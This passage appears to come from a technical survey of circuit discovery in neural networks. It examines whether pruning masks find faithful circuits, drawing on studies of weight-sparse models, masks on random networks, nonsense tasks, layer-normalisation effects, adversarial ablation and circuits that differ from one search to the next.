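To see why step 4 works, suppose the score is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at each of 50 other positions. The quote receives e⁸/(e⁸ + 50) = 98% of the weight, so a value of +1 or −1 arrives almost unchanged.

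The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted, partly to remove unnecessary nodes that the mask had kept. The two neurons, the key and query channel and the value channel have 41 edges in total, including the circuit's 9, and some of the nodes respond to other things elsewhere in the training data. The constant query is also an approximation, since fixing it across all the training data raised the model's loss about 18% as much as a zero ablation did.

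### Do the circuits matter to the model?

Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the task. The model could still do the task when they fixed every node outside the circuit at its mean, but its performance collapsed when they ablated only the circuit's nodes.

Stronger evidence comes from a second task, in which the model must close a list with `]`, or with `]]` if the list is nested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model output `]` when it should output `]]`. This happened in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake, `]]` in place of `]`. Ablation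 on the task's own examples could not have revealed these failures.

Their diagram of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but they simplified it by hand. Attention in layer 3 largely repeats and amplifies the signal from layer 2, so they removed it and scaled up the layer 2 signal to compensate. They had evidence that the layer 3 signal was redundant. Still, the full model uses both layers, so the simplified explanation is easier to read but less complete.

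The circuits also do worse on causal scrubbing, a stricter test. Part of that test replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with values from random training text instead of its mean. Gao and colleagues found this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation and do not claim that their circuits are fully faithful by that standard.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, so this approach cannot directly explain the largest models. As a first step towards explaining dense models, the researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense one. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to output a single quote. This suggests the two models represent quote type in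 related ways, but does not show that the dense model uses the same 12-node circuit.

### Fewer edges in a vision model

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, tested whether sparsity makes an image classifier easier to interpret. The sparse versions came from removing weights from a trained vision transformer and briefly retraining what was left. Zhang then used the masking method from Gao and colleagues to find circuits for 100 image categories. In the table, the edges column gives the circuit's edges as a share of the dense model's edges, and dividing that by the share of weights left gives the next column:

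| Weights removed | Nodes in circuit | Edges in circuit | Share of surviving edges | Circuit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.0% | 32.4% | 32.4% | 89.1% |
| 30% | 36.4% | 26.9% | 38.4% | 92.3% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 19.9% | 39.8% | 90.8% |
| 70% | 41.6% | 12.9% | 43.1% | 89.6% |

At 70% sparsity, the circuits had 2.5 times fewer edges, but the whole network had 3.3 times fewer. The circuits therefore used a larger share of the remaining edges. They also used a larger share of the nodes. Zhang warns that the lower edge count partly reflects the network's sparsity. Judging by these figures, sparsity may account for the whole reduction.

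Other measures showed no systematic gain either. Neither the neurons nor the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the sparse models became consistently more selective for one category. Maps of which pixels influenced the answer improved slightly with light pruning, but at 70% sparsity one of their two scores was worse than at lower sparsity and the other was better.

This does not refute Gao and colleagues, who trained models with up to 99.9% of their weights at zero. Zhang removed at most 70% of the weights in the models used for these tests, and did so after training. A network trained under Gao and colleagues' constraint may organise itself differently from one pruned after training. But the vision results show that a lower edge count does not establish that a model's parts have become easier to understand.

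### Ordinary neurons can also give small circuits

Researchers use autoencoders and sparse training on the assumption that an ordinary model's neurons are a poor unit for circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. An MLP computes a long list of activations by applying a nonlinear function to each value separately, then multiplies the list by a matrix to produce its output. Earlier work had usually masked the coordinates of the output rather than the activations. The matrix can spread one active neuron's effect over thousands of these coordinates, so a circuit may need many of them to capture what a single neuron does.

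They tested both units on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with mean ablation and integrated gradients. Circuits made of the inner activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP, an attribution method that treats each nonlinear step as linear around the current input, reduced the size further. About 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and removing them almost eliminated the model's preference for the correct verb. These circuits were about as small as those built from autoencoder features, even though the feature circuits could include error nodes. In Gemma 2 9B, neurons were again competitive with features.

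The figure of 200 covers only MLP neurons, and the attention heads still run in full. A small circuit also still has to be interpreted. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. Changing the activations of the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, as they expected. But they say a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

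### Model, unit or search

The 100-fold difference in Llama comes entirely from the choice of unit, because the model, task and attribution method were the same. A large circuit is therefore weak evidence that a model spreads a computation over many parts. The search method also affects the result, as the comparison between trained masks and attribution in the sparse models shows.

The 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models is better evidence about the models themselves, since Gao and colleagues used the same unit and the same search for both. Zhang's results show that we should also check whether the circuit has fewer nodes and whether it has shrunk by more than the whole network.

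Node counts also don't measure how much computation a circuit leaves unexplained. The string-closing diagram shows every weight that its circuit uses. A 20-feature circuit in Gemma leaves out the roughly ten layers between one autoencoder and the next, and each feature is a direction across thousands of coordinates. Gao and colleagues make the related criticism that circuits built on learned features may partly reflect the abstractions researchers chose.

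The choice of unit also matters for the string-editing circuits of Mondorf and colleagues. They masked module outputs, the kind of unit that gave the much larger circuits in Llama, so masking the activations inside the MLPs might reveal a far smaller copy circuit in their model.

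## Tests of whether a mask invents a circuit

Choosing which parts of a network to switch off is a way of training it, so a search can return a small circuit that does the task well through a mechanism the original model never used. The clearest evidence of this risk comes from pruning research, where a well-chosen mask can make a network of random weights perform a real task.

### Masks on untrained networks

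*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan et al., 2019) trained masks on image classifiers whose weights stayed at their random starting values. Each weight had a learned probability of being on. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman et al., 2019) gave each weight a score and kept the highest-scoring share in every layer. It used a straight-through gradient, so a discarded weight could return. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) used clipped random gates much like hard concrete ones, but with Gaussian noise.

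| Untrained network | Images | Weights kept | Accuracy with mask | Accuracy with trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (Zhou and colleagues) | Handwritten digits | 11% to 93% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Four convolutional layers (Zhou and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 11% to 93% | 65.4% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 (Ramanujan and colleagues) | ImageNet | 30% | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 (Ramanujan and colleagues) | ImageNet | 30% | 73.3% | 78.1% |
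| ResNet-50 (Tsayag and Lindenbaum) | CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 83.1% | – |
| Wide ResNet-50 (Tsayag and Lindenbaum) | CIFAR-10 | 9.5% | 88% | – |
| ViT-base, a transformer (Tsayag and Lindenbaum) | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 76% | – |
| Swin-T, a transformer (Tsayag and Lindenbaum) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 80% | 87.3% |

The range for Zhou and colleagues covers all their masks, and the accuracy is for the best size. A random network without a mask gets about 10% of the digits right, which is chance. On ImageNet, the masked Wide ResNet-50 did as well as a trained ResNet-34, which has slightly more weights than the mask kept.

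Ramanujan and colleagues offer a simple reason to expect this. Suppose a given subnetwork has a tiny probability q of doing the task well. If the network has S subnetworks, and we treat them as independent, the probability that none of them works is

(1 − q)^S.

S doubles with every extra weight, so in a large network this probability is close to zero. The experiments fit the argument. Widening the network raised accuracy even when the subnetwork kept the same number of weights. Masks did worst when they kept almost all or almost none of the weights, which leaves few combinations to choose from.

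An untrained network contains no learned algorithm, so any skill the masked network has must come from the mask. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show that a trained model already had the mechanism, and the results with about 10% of the weights suggest that keeping only a small fraction does little to rule out an invented circuit. But these masks had far more freedom than those in most circuit searches. Wide ResNet-50 has 69 million weights to gate, while Mondorf and colleagues gated 15,360 neurons. The loss Mondorf and colleagues used also rewards agreement with the full model, so a mask trained with it on a random network would learn to copy that network's useless outputs.

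### Random encoders as a control

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used random networks to measure how much a mask can learn by itself. They were studying which linguistic properties the language model BERT had learned in training. An ordinary probe is a separate classifier, which may learn the task itself rather than find it in the model. They instead used subnetwork probing, which Conmy and colleagues later adapted. This method learns a mask over the model's frozen weights and otherwise trains only a simple output layer.

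In the main version, each gate controls the 768 weights of one neuron in one matrix. With 72 matrices, the mask has 55,296 on/off values, whereas the classifier they compared it with has about 1.2 million real-valued weights. They ran both probes on the trained model, on a copy with random layers but the original word embeddings, and on a copy in which everything was random:

| Task | Probe | Trained model | Random layers | Everything random |
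|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech | Classifier | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical dependencies | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Grammatical dependencies | Classifier | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | Classifier | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the mask is better than the classifier at finding what a model has learned and less able to learn a task from nothing. The scores on the trained model support the first claim, but the evidence for the second is weaker. With random layers, the two probes score within about a point of each other on every task. With everything random, the mask does much worse than the classifier only on names.

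The control is more useful for judging a single score. A mask tags parts of speech with 93% accuracy on BERT's trained layers and 87.5% on random layers, so the 93% alone is not good evidence about what the trained layers do. Cao and colleagues point out that the word embeddings already contain much of what this task needs. For grammatical dependencies, the trained layers add more than 32 points, so the mask must be relying on something that BERT learned.

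The control's result also depends on the size penalty. At the strongest of the four penalties Cao and colleagues tried, the mask scored 50.7 for names on the trained model and 57.6 on the model with random layers. They think this penalty makes the subnetwork too small. A control run at one penalty is therefore weak evidence about a circuit found at another.

They also looked at which layers the surviving weights were in. In the trained model, each subnetwork was concentrated in particular layers. The one for parts of speech was lowest, followed by the ones for dependencies and then names, which is the order earlier work with classifiers had found. In the random model, the surviving weights were spread evenly. This is separate evidence that the masks had found structure from training, because if they had built their own solutions, there would be no reason for the weights to be concentrated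 in those layers.

### A nonsense task

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested the pruning method that Gao and colleagues applied to models with few connections. Drori trained two-layer transformers on simple stories, one dense and three sparse, with between 0.5 and 1.4 million non-zero weights. The masks used zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss.

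The main result of Gao and colleagues mostly held up. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she", using five male and five female names. Drori then changed the right answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit with a loss below 0.05, which means the required word typically had a probability above 95%. This circuit needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

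Drori had cited the results on random networks as a reason for suspicion. A reader objected that someone who searches through enough random scraps of metal will eventually find one that works as a screw, but the shape of a real screw is still evidence of its purpose. The reader conceded having confused these results with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which concerns subnetworks that researchers go on to train. The objection is still partly valid, because a mask's success on random weights doesn't discredit every mask on a trained model, as long as the trained model gives clearly better or smaller circuits than the control does.

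By that standard, the threefold difference in size is some evidence that the 10-node circuit uses something the model learned, and Drori calls it somewhat reassuring. But if the circuit for the real task had 30 nodes, its size would not be evidence of this, because 30 nodes are enough for a task the model never learned.

The nonsense task is also easier than it sounds. The full model already distinguishes male from female names, so the mask may only have had to connect that distinction to different words. Splitting the ten names at random would be a harder test, since no existing distinction would help. The test also applies only to masks trained on correct answers, as Gao and colleagues' are, because a mask trained on the full model's outputs can't be given a nonsense target.

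### When a circuit works differently from its model

Drori then compared how the circuits and the full model work internally. The pronoun circuit used one attention head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contained none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head averaged uniformly over all the tokens so far. The circuit still worked because the value nodes it kept respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

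For "when leo ran to the beach,", with each word and the comma as one token, uniform attention gives the name a weight of 1/7. If a value node is +1 on female names, −1 on male names and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs −1/7. The sign is right, and later steps can amplify it. Drori says the full model could not have worked this way, presumably because the head's other value nodes respond to other words and would add signals to the average. Anyone who read only the circuit would miss the step in which attention picks out the name.

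Some nodes also had different meanings in the circuit and the full model:

| Node | Activation in the circuit | Activation in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, in a circuit for a simplified IOI task | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Layer 1 attention output, same task | Sign depends on the gender of the first name | Does not depend on the first name at the last token |
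| Layer 1 MLP output, in a question-mark circuit | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | Does not show whether the sentence is a question |

A mask can invent a circuit even if it gates activations instead of weights. Suppose a node adds two inputs. One is +1 when the first name is female and −1 when it is male, and the other is the reverse. The sum is always zero, so in the full model the node carries no information about the name. If the mask switches off the source of the second input, the node becomes a gender detector, although its weights have not changed. Comparing each node's activations in the circuit and in the full model would reveal the change, and takes only one run of each.

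The most serious failure appeared on prompts not used for pruning. In the simplified IOI task, the model completes sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with a pronoun for the first person named, here "him". Drori pruned only on prompts where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender.

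Drori ran the search 100 times on one model, with different starting values and data orders, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. On same-gender prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the 77 circuits gave it a probability near zero, which means they had found only the rule based on the second name. (Drori shows the distribution but does not give a count.)

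The choice of prompts made this failure possible, because the training data didn't favour one rule over the other. Adding same-gender prompts would have separated the two rules, but researchers often don't know which distinctions their prompts leave out. A mask trained to match the full model's outputs has the same weakness, because both rules match those outputs on the training prompts.

Drori concludes that the full model must have been using the first name. The model could also be using the second name to a lesser extent, which would help explain why it does slightly better (89%) on opposite-gender prompts. In that case, some of the failed circuits may have isolated a minor part of the model instead of inventing a rule. They would still be poor descriptions of how the model usually finds the answer.

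Drori also tried to measure directly what the circuits had missed, by ranking nodes by how much ablating each one raised the full model's loss, then counting how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit Drori looked at did badly. However, many of the missing nodes were active on nearly all inputs and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that they work like constant offsets that keep other activations in their normal range, and so doubts that this measure is the right test of faithfulness.

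### How normalisation can magnify a weak signal

One reason such small circuits can reach a low loss is layer normalisation. At several points in a transformer, including just before the output, this step divides the residual stream by its overall size, measured as the root mean square of its coordinates. In a zero-ablated circuit, it has the following effect:

1. The circuit keeps few nodes, so the residual stream is a sum of fewer terms and is usually smaller.
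2. Layer normalisation divides by this smaller size, which magnifies whatever is left.
3. A weak signal for the right token becomes strong enough to give a confident answer.

Suppose 30 nodes each add 0.1 to the logit difference between the right and wrong tokens, for a total of 3. If the residual stream in the full model has a root mean square of 1, the final normalisation leaves the difference at 3, which gives the right token a 95% probability of being chosen over the wrong one. Suppose a circuit then keeps only five of these nodes, and the root mean square falls to 0.1. The logit difference is 0.5 before normalisation and 0.5/0.1 = 5 after it, which raises the probability to 99%. Dividing by the full model's root mean square of 1 would instead leave the difference at 0.5, for a probability of only 62%.

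Zhou and colleagues had deliberately added a similar effect by multiplying the weights in each layer by the total number of weights divided by the number the mask kept. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of an untrained network with six convolutional layers from 65.3% to 76.3%, close to the 78.3% it reached with trained weights.

Drori measured the residual stream just before the final normalisation and found that it was indeed smaller in the circuit. To remove the effect, Drori ran the full model on each batch, saved every normalisation divisor, and reused them in the circuit. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach a given loss, as we would expect if the explanation is right.

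Freezing the divisors did not reliably produce better circuits. The IOI circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in the model that was 3,072 coordinates wide but, to Drori's surprise, worse in the model that was 1,024 wide. One possible reason is that Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice would have affected every run in a group.

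The ablation value probably matters here too. A mean-ablated node still adds its average to the residual stream, so the stream should shrink less than under zero ablation. Drori suggests in hindsight that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes.

A commenter was surprised that zero ablation gave the smaller circuits, because their group had generally found the opposite in similar experiments. Nobody in the discussion explained the difference. Drori used different models and tasks from Gao and colleagues, who pruned on Python code with mean ablation and found at least one circuit that correctly predicted mistakes in the full model. Drori's study therefore shows that this kind of pruning can produce misleading circuits, but not how often Gao and colleagues' circuits are misleading. Drori blames the pruning algorithm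 and draws no conclusion about whether training sparse models is worthwhile.

### Switching some of the discarded nodes back on

Another commenter had seen similar problems when pruning circuits from a language model, and blamed the practice of ablating all the discarded nodes at once. In a large graph, a search can choose which nodes to discard so that the effects of removing them cancel or combine to give almost any result. The commenter proposed testing the circuit with some of the discarded nodes still active.

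In this test, each node in the circuit has a gate of 1. Each discarded node i has a gate r_i, which can be anywhere from 0 (fully ablated) to 1 (fully active). The ordinary test sets every r_i to 0. The stricter test looks for the worst case,

max over r of L(circuit on, discarded nodes at r),

and uses gradient ascent to find it, adjusting r to make the loss as high as possible. Researchers call this an adversarial ablation. A less demanding version draws r at random and averages the loss.

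This test would rule out the nonsense circuit immediately. When every r_i is 1, the full model is intact, so a circuit can pass only if the full model also has a low loss. The full model continues the sentence with "he" or "she", so no circuit for "is" and "when" could pass. The test also removes the benefit of layer normalisation, because active nodes restore the size of the residual stream. The commenter therefore saw no need to freeze the divisors. A circuit with uniform attention would probably fail once value nodes that respond to other words became active.

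Random ablation is a much weaker test than adversarial ablation when the effects of many discarded nodes cancel. Suppose 100 of the discarded nodes each add 1 to the output and 100 each subtract 1. Ablating all 200 doesn't change the output. If each gate gets a random value between 0 and 1, the output typically moves by about 4. An adversarial search can leave the 100 positive nodes on and turn the others off, which moves the output by 100.

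The stricter test is also monotonic in the sense of Hadad and colleagues, because adding a node to a circuit that passes cannot make it fail. Removing nodes one at a time would therefore lead to a subset-minimal circuit if we could find the true worst case at each step, but gradient ascent isn't guaranteed to find it.

A circuit can pass the test and still be incomplete. In the OR model, C₁ produces the right answer whether C₂ is on or off, so C₁ alone passes. The IOI circuit based on the second name might also pass if the full model contains that mechanism, because both rules give the same answer on the prompts used for pruning.

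### Random and adversarial ablation in parameter decomposition

Researchers developed these tests for parameter decomposition, which tries to split a model's weights into parts that each carry out a small piece of its computation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that reproducing the output with only the active parts isn't enough, since parts unrelated to the model's real mechanisms might also do so. If the other parts are truly inactive on an input, partly removing any combination of them shouldn't change the output.

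Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turned this requirement into a training loss. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. For every input, a small network predicts the importance g of each piece, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

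with r drawn at random between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 is always fully on, and a piece with g = 0 can take any value. The loss compares the result with the full model's output, and a penalty keeps g low. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models they tried.

The noise in hard concrete gates fades as a gate settles, so by the end of training the circuit is almost never run with its discarded parts on. In this method, an unimportant piece is on at half strength on average throughout training. The same formula could work for a mask trained by continuous sparsification, with σ(βs) in place of g.

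In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added adversarial ablation and applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, 205 pieces were important at each token position.

A method with spare capacity can invent parts by splitting one real mechanism into many narrow pieces, each suited to a few inputs. With ordinary ablation, these pieces can reproduce the output perfectly, because only the chosen piece is on. When the unchosen pieces can also be on, their effects add up and spoil the output. To check for invented parts, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times that of their main run, and between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed in use each time. In transcoders, which imitate a model's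 MLPs with learned features, the number in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

The decomposed model is still only an approximation. The original has a loss of 2.71 on held-out text. With only the important pieces on, the loss is 2.94, a level the original had reached after about 12% of its training. With random ablation it is 2.84. The adversarial results depend on how long the search for the worst case runs:

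| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps of adversarial search and not at all robust to 160. They don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because a long enough search over thousands of pieces could add up tiny, meaningless effects until they overwhelmed even a correct circuit. To make this harder, they require the search to use the same r for a given piece across a whole batch of text, so that it cannot tailor the ablation to each input. There is no agreed number of steps that a faithful circuit should survive, so reports of an adversarial score should state the search budget as well as the metric and ablation value.

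## Repeated searches that return different circuits

Repeating a search is a simple way to check whether a mask reflects the model or chance in training. Two studies that did this got very different results. Mondorf and colleagues trained five masks for the prepend operation with different random seeds and got the same mask every time (an IoU, or overlap, of 1.0). Each mask keeps about 6,000 of the model's 15,360 neurons, and two random sets of that size would have an IoU of about 0.24. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits in GPT-2 small that both give the right name on every prompt but share only 4.1% of their edges.

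### Looking for a circuit that avoids the last one

Chen and colleagues wanted to test the assumption that each of a model's abilities depends on a single mechanism, or nearly so. They used DiscoGP with gates on edges only and zero ablation. Once a search had returned a circuit with edges R, they added a penalty for reusing those edges in the next search:

L = L_faith + λ_s·L_sparse + λ_c·L_complete + λ_o · (1/|E|) · Σ_{e in R} σ(l_e)

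Here σ(l_e) is the probability that edge e is open, and |E| is the number of edges in the model. The sparsity loss has the same form but covers all edges. Opening a new edge therefore adds a penalty of λ_s/|E|, while opening one from R adds (λ_s + λ_o)/|E|. The search can still reuse an edge, but only if the edge lowers the other losses enough to offset the larger penalty.

The two IOI circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96. Two random edge sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is about twice the chance level, though Chen and colleagues describe it as near chance. The circuits also share many heads and MLPs, with a node IoU of 0.64 compared with about 0.54 for random node sets of the same sizes. They differ mainly in which connections they keep between those components. Removing either circuit left the model choosing the right name about 46% of the time, close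 to guessing.

Chen and colleagues repeated the search on other tasks, including several kinds of grammatical agreement. They also ran 20 searches per task, with and without the penalty. Without it, the searches differed only in their random starting values and gate noise. Here are five of the tasks:

| Task | IoU of two circuits, with penalty | IoU of two circuits, seeds only | Edges in all 20 / in any, with penalty | Edges in all 20 / in any, seeds only |
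|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.041 | 0.185 | 11 / 7,382 | 20 / 6,560 |
| "Margaret is describing" herself/himself | 0.062 | 0.210 | 15 / 5,791 | 21 / 4,758 |
| "Ruth wasn't discussing" herself/themselves | 0.053 | 0.211 | 10 / 4,890 | 26 / 4,531 |
| "This woman sees these" eyes/eye | 0.058 | 0.228 | 17 / 3,440 | 17 / 3,134 |
| Python documentation | 0.110 | 0.213 | 18 / 7,314 | 39 / 6,719 |

The 20 IOI circuits found with the penalty averaged 99.6% accuracy and 929 edges. Accuracy was lower on some of the other tasks, and one circuit scored 82%. Circuits found in Pythia-160M, another small model, overlapped in the same way, but its IOI circuits averaged about 80% accuracy, so they are weaker evidence that equally good alternatives exist.

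The IoU of 0.041 is at the low end even for searches with the penalty. The first two IOI circuits in the series of 20 have 1,654 distinct edges between them and share 213, an IoU of 0.13.

### What the twenty circuits have in common

Chen and colleagues conclude that more searches do not converge on a common core, because the set of edges found in every circuit keeps shrinking. That set cannot grow as circuits are added, so the useful comparison is with chance. Twenty random circuits of the same size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, whereas the IOI circuits have 20 without the penalty and 11 with it. Random circuits would also use about 15,000 different edges between them, more than twice the 6,560 that the seed-only searches used, so the searches clearly draw on a limited part of the model.

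The shared edges also account for most of the accuracy. Chen and colleagues kept only the edges that all their IOI circuits had in common and set everything else to zero. The remaining 11 edges still gave more than 90% accuracy. The other 900 or so edges in a typical circuit therefore add less than ten points, although some may lower the training loss without affecting accuracy. Much of the difference between these circuits is in edges that hardly affect accuracy.

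An exhaustive search within the 11 edges found a circuit of three that scores 86.7%. It is a single path:

input → first MLP → value input of head 7 in layer 10 → output

Layer and head numbers count from zero. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the score of the correct name in the full model, which suggests how the three edges can solve the task. The circuit leaves out the head's query and key inputs, so the head gives every token equal weight. In the standard example, "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. A head that lowers the score of every name it attends to would lower the score of "John" about twice as much, leaving "Mary" with the higher score.

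If this explanation is right, the circuit gets the correct answer from a head that normally makes that answer less likely. The circuit would also lower the scores of both names relative to other words, so it probably would not complete the sentence with either name. The test cannot detect this because it only compares the probabilities of the two names. Checking the head's attention and the circuit's top prediction would show whether the explanation is right.

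### Are the three edges needed?

Removing all three edges from the circuits found with the penalty reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues banned the three edges from the search, DiscoGP could not find an IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. These results suggest that the three edges form a core that DiscoGP needs to find an accurate IOI circuit.

They argue that the core only looks essential because IOI mixes two sentence patterns. The answer is always the first name in the sentence in one pattern and the second in the other. When they searched on each pattern separately, they found sparse circuits that performed well without any of the three edges. But splitting the patterns makes the task easier, because a circuit that always predicts the first name in the sentence would get every prompt of one pattern right without detecting which name is repeated. So these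 searches do not show that the model has another way to solve the mixed task.

Chen and colleagues also removed the edges from the otherwise intact model. Accuracy stayed above 99.7% when they removed any one edge, but fell to between 31% and 32% when they removed any two or all three. They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. The results for pairs are hard to explain, since the three edges form one path and removing any one of them breaks it. An accuracy of 31% on a two-way choice also means that the model chose the wrong name more often than it would by guessing, so it had not just lost the ability to choose. The experiment is worth repeating before building on it.

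Similarly, the circuits' success with everything else set to zero shows what their edges can do alone, but not that the intact model uses them in that way. It therefore doesn't establish Chen and colleagues' claim that the alternative circuits are already active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage.

### A counting argument for many circuits

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that low-overlap circuits should exist. The idea is that a large model has far more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, so some very different circuits must produce nearly the same output. It has five steps:

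1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount J_e(x) to the logits on prompt x. The output of a circuit C is then approximately z₀(x) + Σ_{e in C} J_e(x), where z₀(x) is the same for every circuit.
2. Put the logits for all prompts into one list of D numbers, and round each to the nearest multiple of δ. If no edge can change a number by more than B, circuits with s edges can produce at most K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D different rounded lists.
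3. Let N be the number of circuits with s edges. If N is larger than K, at least two circuits have the same rounded list, and their outputs differ by at most δ.
4. Let V be the number of circuits whose IoU with a given circuit is above τ. If N/K > 1 + V, some pair with the same rounded list has an IoU of τ or less.
5. Suppose the full model's top logit always leads the next by at least γ. A circuit whose logits are all within γ/2 of the model's will then give the same top answer.

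The proof has a gap between its third and fifth steps. Counting shows that two circuits agree with each other, but both could differ from the full model. The proof connects them to the model by assuming that a pruned circuit's logits stay close to the model's, which a faithfulness test is supposed to establish.

The other assumptions are also strong for circuits this small. The proof assumes that edge effects are linear near the full model, but these circuits leave out about 97% of the model's edges. It also omits layer normalisation, which can greatly magnify a weak signal in a small circuit.

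Even with those assumptions, the counting condition is hard to meet. The fourth step requires K to be smaller than about one divided by the probability that two random circuits have an IoU above τ. For GPT-2's 32,491 edges, 928 edges per circuit and τ = 0.041, that probability is around 1 in 10¹⁴. If no edge can change a logit by more than δ, then K is 1,857^D, which exceeds 10¹⁴ once D reaches 5. The proof would therefore cover at most four numbers, such as the logit differences on four prompts. Low-overlap circuits may still exist when the condition fails, but the evidence for them has to come from the experiments.

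The argument helps explain why the choice of loss matters. A test based on two names constrains one number per prompt, while matching the full output distribution constrains about 50,000, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary. When a circuit has to match more numbers, fewer alternatives are likely to remain.

### Why the five seeds agreed

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the loss directly with Edge Pruning. They ran it with its usual loss, the KL divergence from the full model's distribution, and with a cross-entropy loss for the task alone. They then found the lowest IoU between circuits from different seeds:

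| Task | Loss | Lowest IoU | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Full distribution | 0.340 | 499 | 97.0% |
| IOI | Task only | 0.064 | 320 | 98.7% |
| Python documentation | Full distribution | 0.344 | 3,428 | 88.3% |
| Python documentation | Task only | 0.109 | 1,749 | 99.8% |

The circuits trained on the full distribution are larger, but size explains very little of the difference, because random IOI circuits of either size would have an IoU below 0.01. Chen and colleagues think the full-distribution loss only makes the circuits look stable, by keeping edges that affect the rest of the output and not the task itself. But someone studying how the model computes its output needs to explain those edges too. In IOI, they may include the edges that make the model produce a name at all.

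Mondorf and colleagues also matched the full distribution, at every token of the answer, which is probably one reason their masks agreed. It cannot be the only reason, because Edge Pruning's circuits still differed a good deal under that loss.

The gates' starting values are another likely cause. For prepend, Mondorf and colleagues started every gate at s = 0, and continuous sparsification adds no noise to the gates. The seeds therefore changed only things like the order of the training examples, which 500 passes through the data would largely average out. DiscoGP and Edge Pruning start each run from different random gate values and draw new noise at every step. The studies also differ in their models and in whether they mask neurons or edges, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

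The five masks were identical, so the order of the examples did not determine which neurons the search kept. The prepend circuit may still not be unique, because a search can make the same arbitrary choice every time. In the OR model, for example, gradient descent always keeps whichever node starts slightly higher. Switching from mean to zero ablation also gave a different prepend mask.

A stronger test would start each gate at a different random value, or add Chen and colleagues' penalty to the continuous sparsification objective:

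λ · Σ_i σ(βs_i) + λ_o · Σ_{i in R} σ(βs_i)

If the search then found an equally faithful circuit with few neurons in R, the original mask would not be unique. If faithfulness fell sharply as λ_o increased, that would be evidence that the model has no good alternative, but the search could also have missed one.

### How many would pass a stricter test?

Chen and colleagues judged their circuits by size, accuracy on a two-way choice, and the model's accuracy with the circuit removed. Several results suggest that fewer of these circuits would pass a closer comparison with the model. The DiscoGP circuit that Haider and colleagues tested usually chose the right name but matched the full model's output distribution very poorly. In Drori's 100 searches, many of the circuits that did well on the training prompts failed on new prompts.

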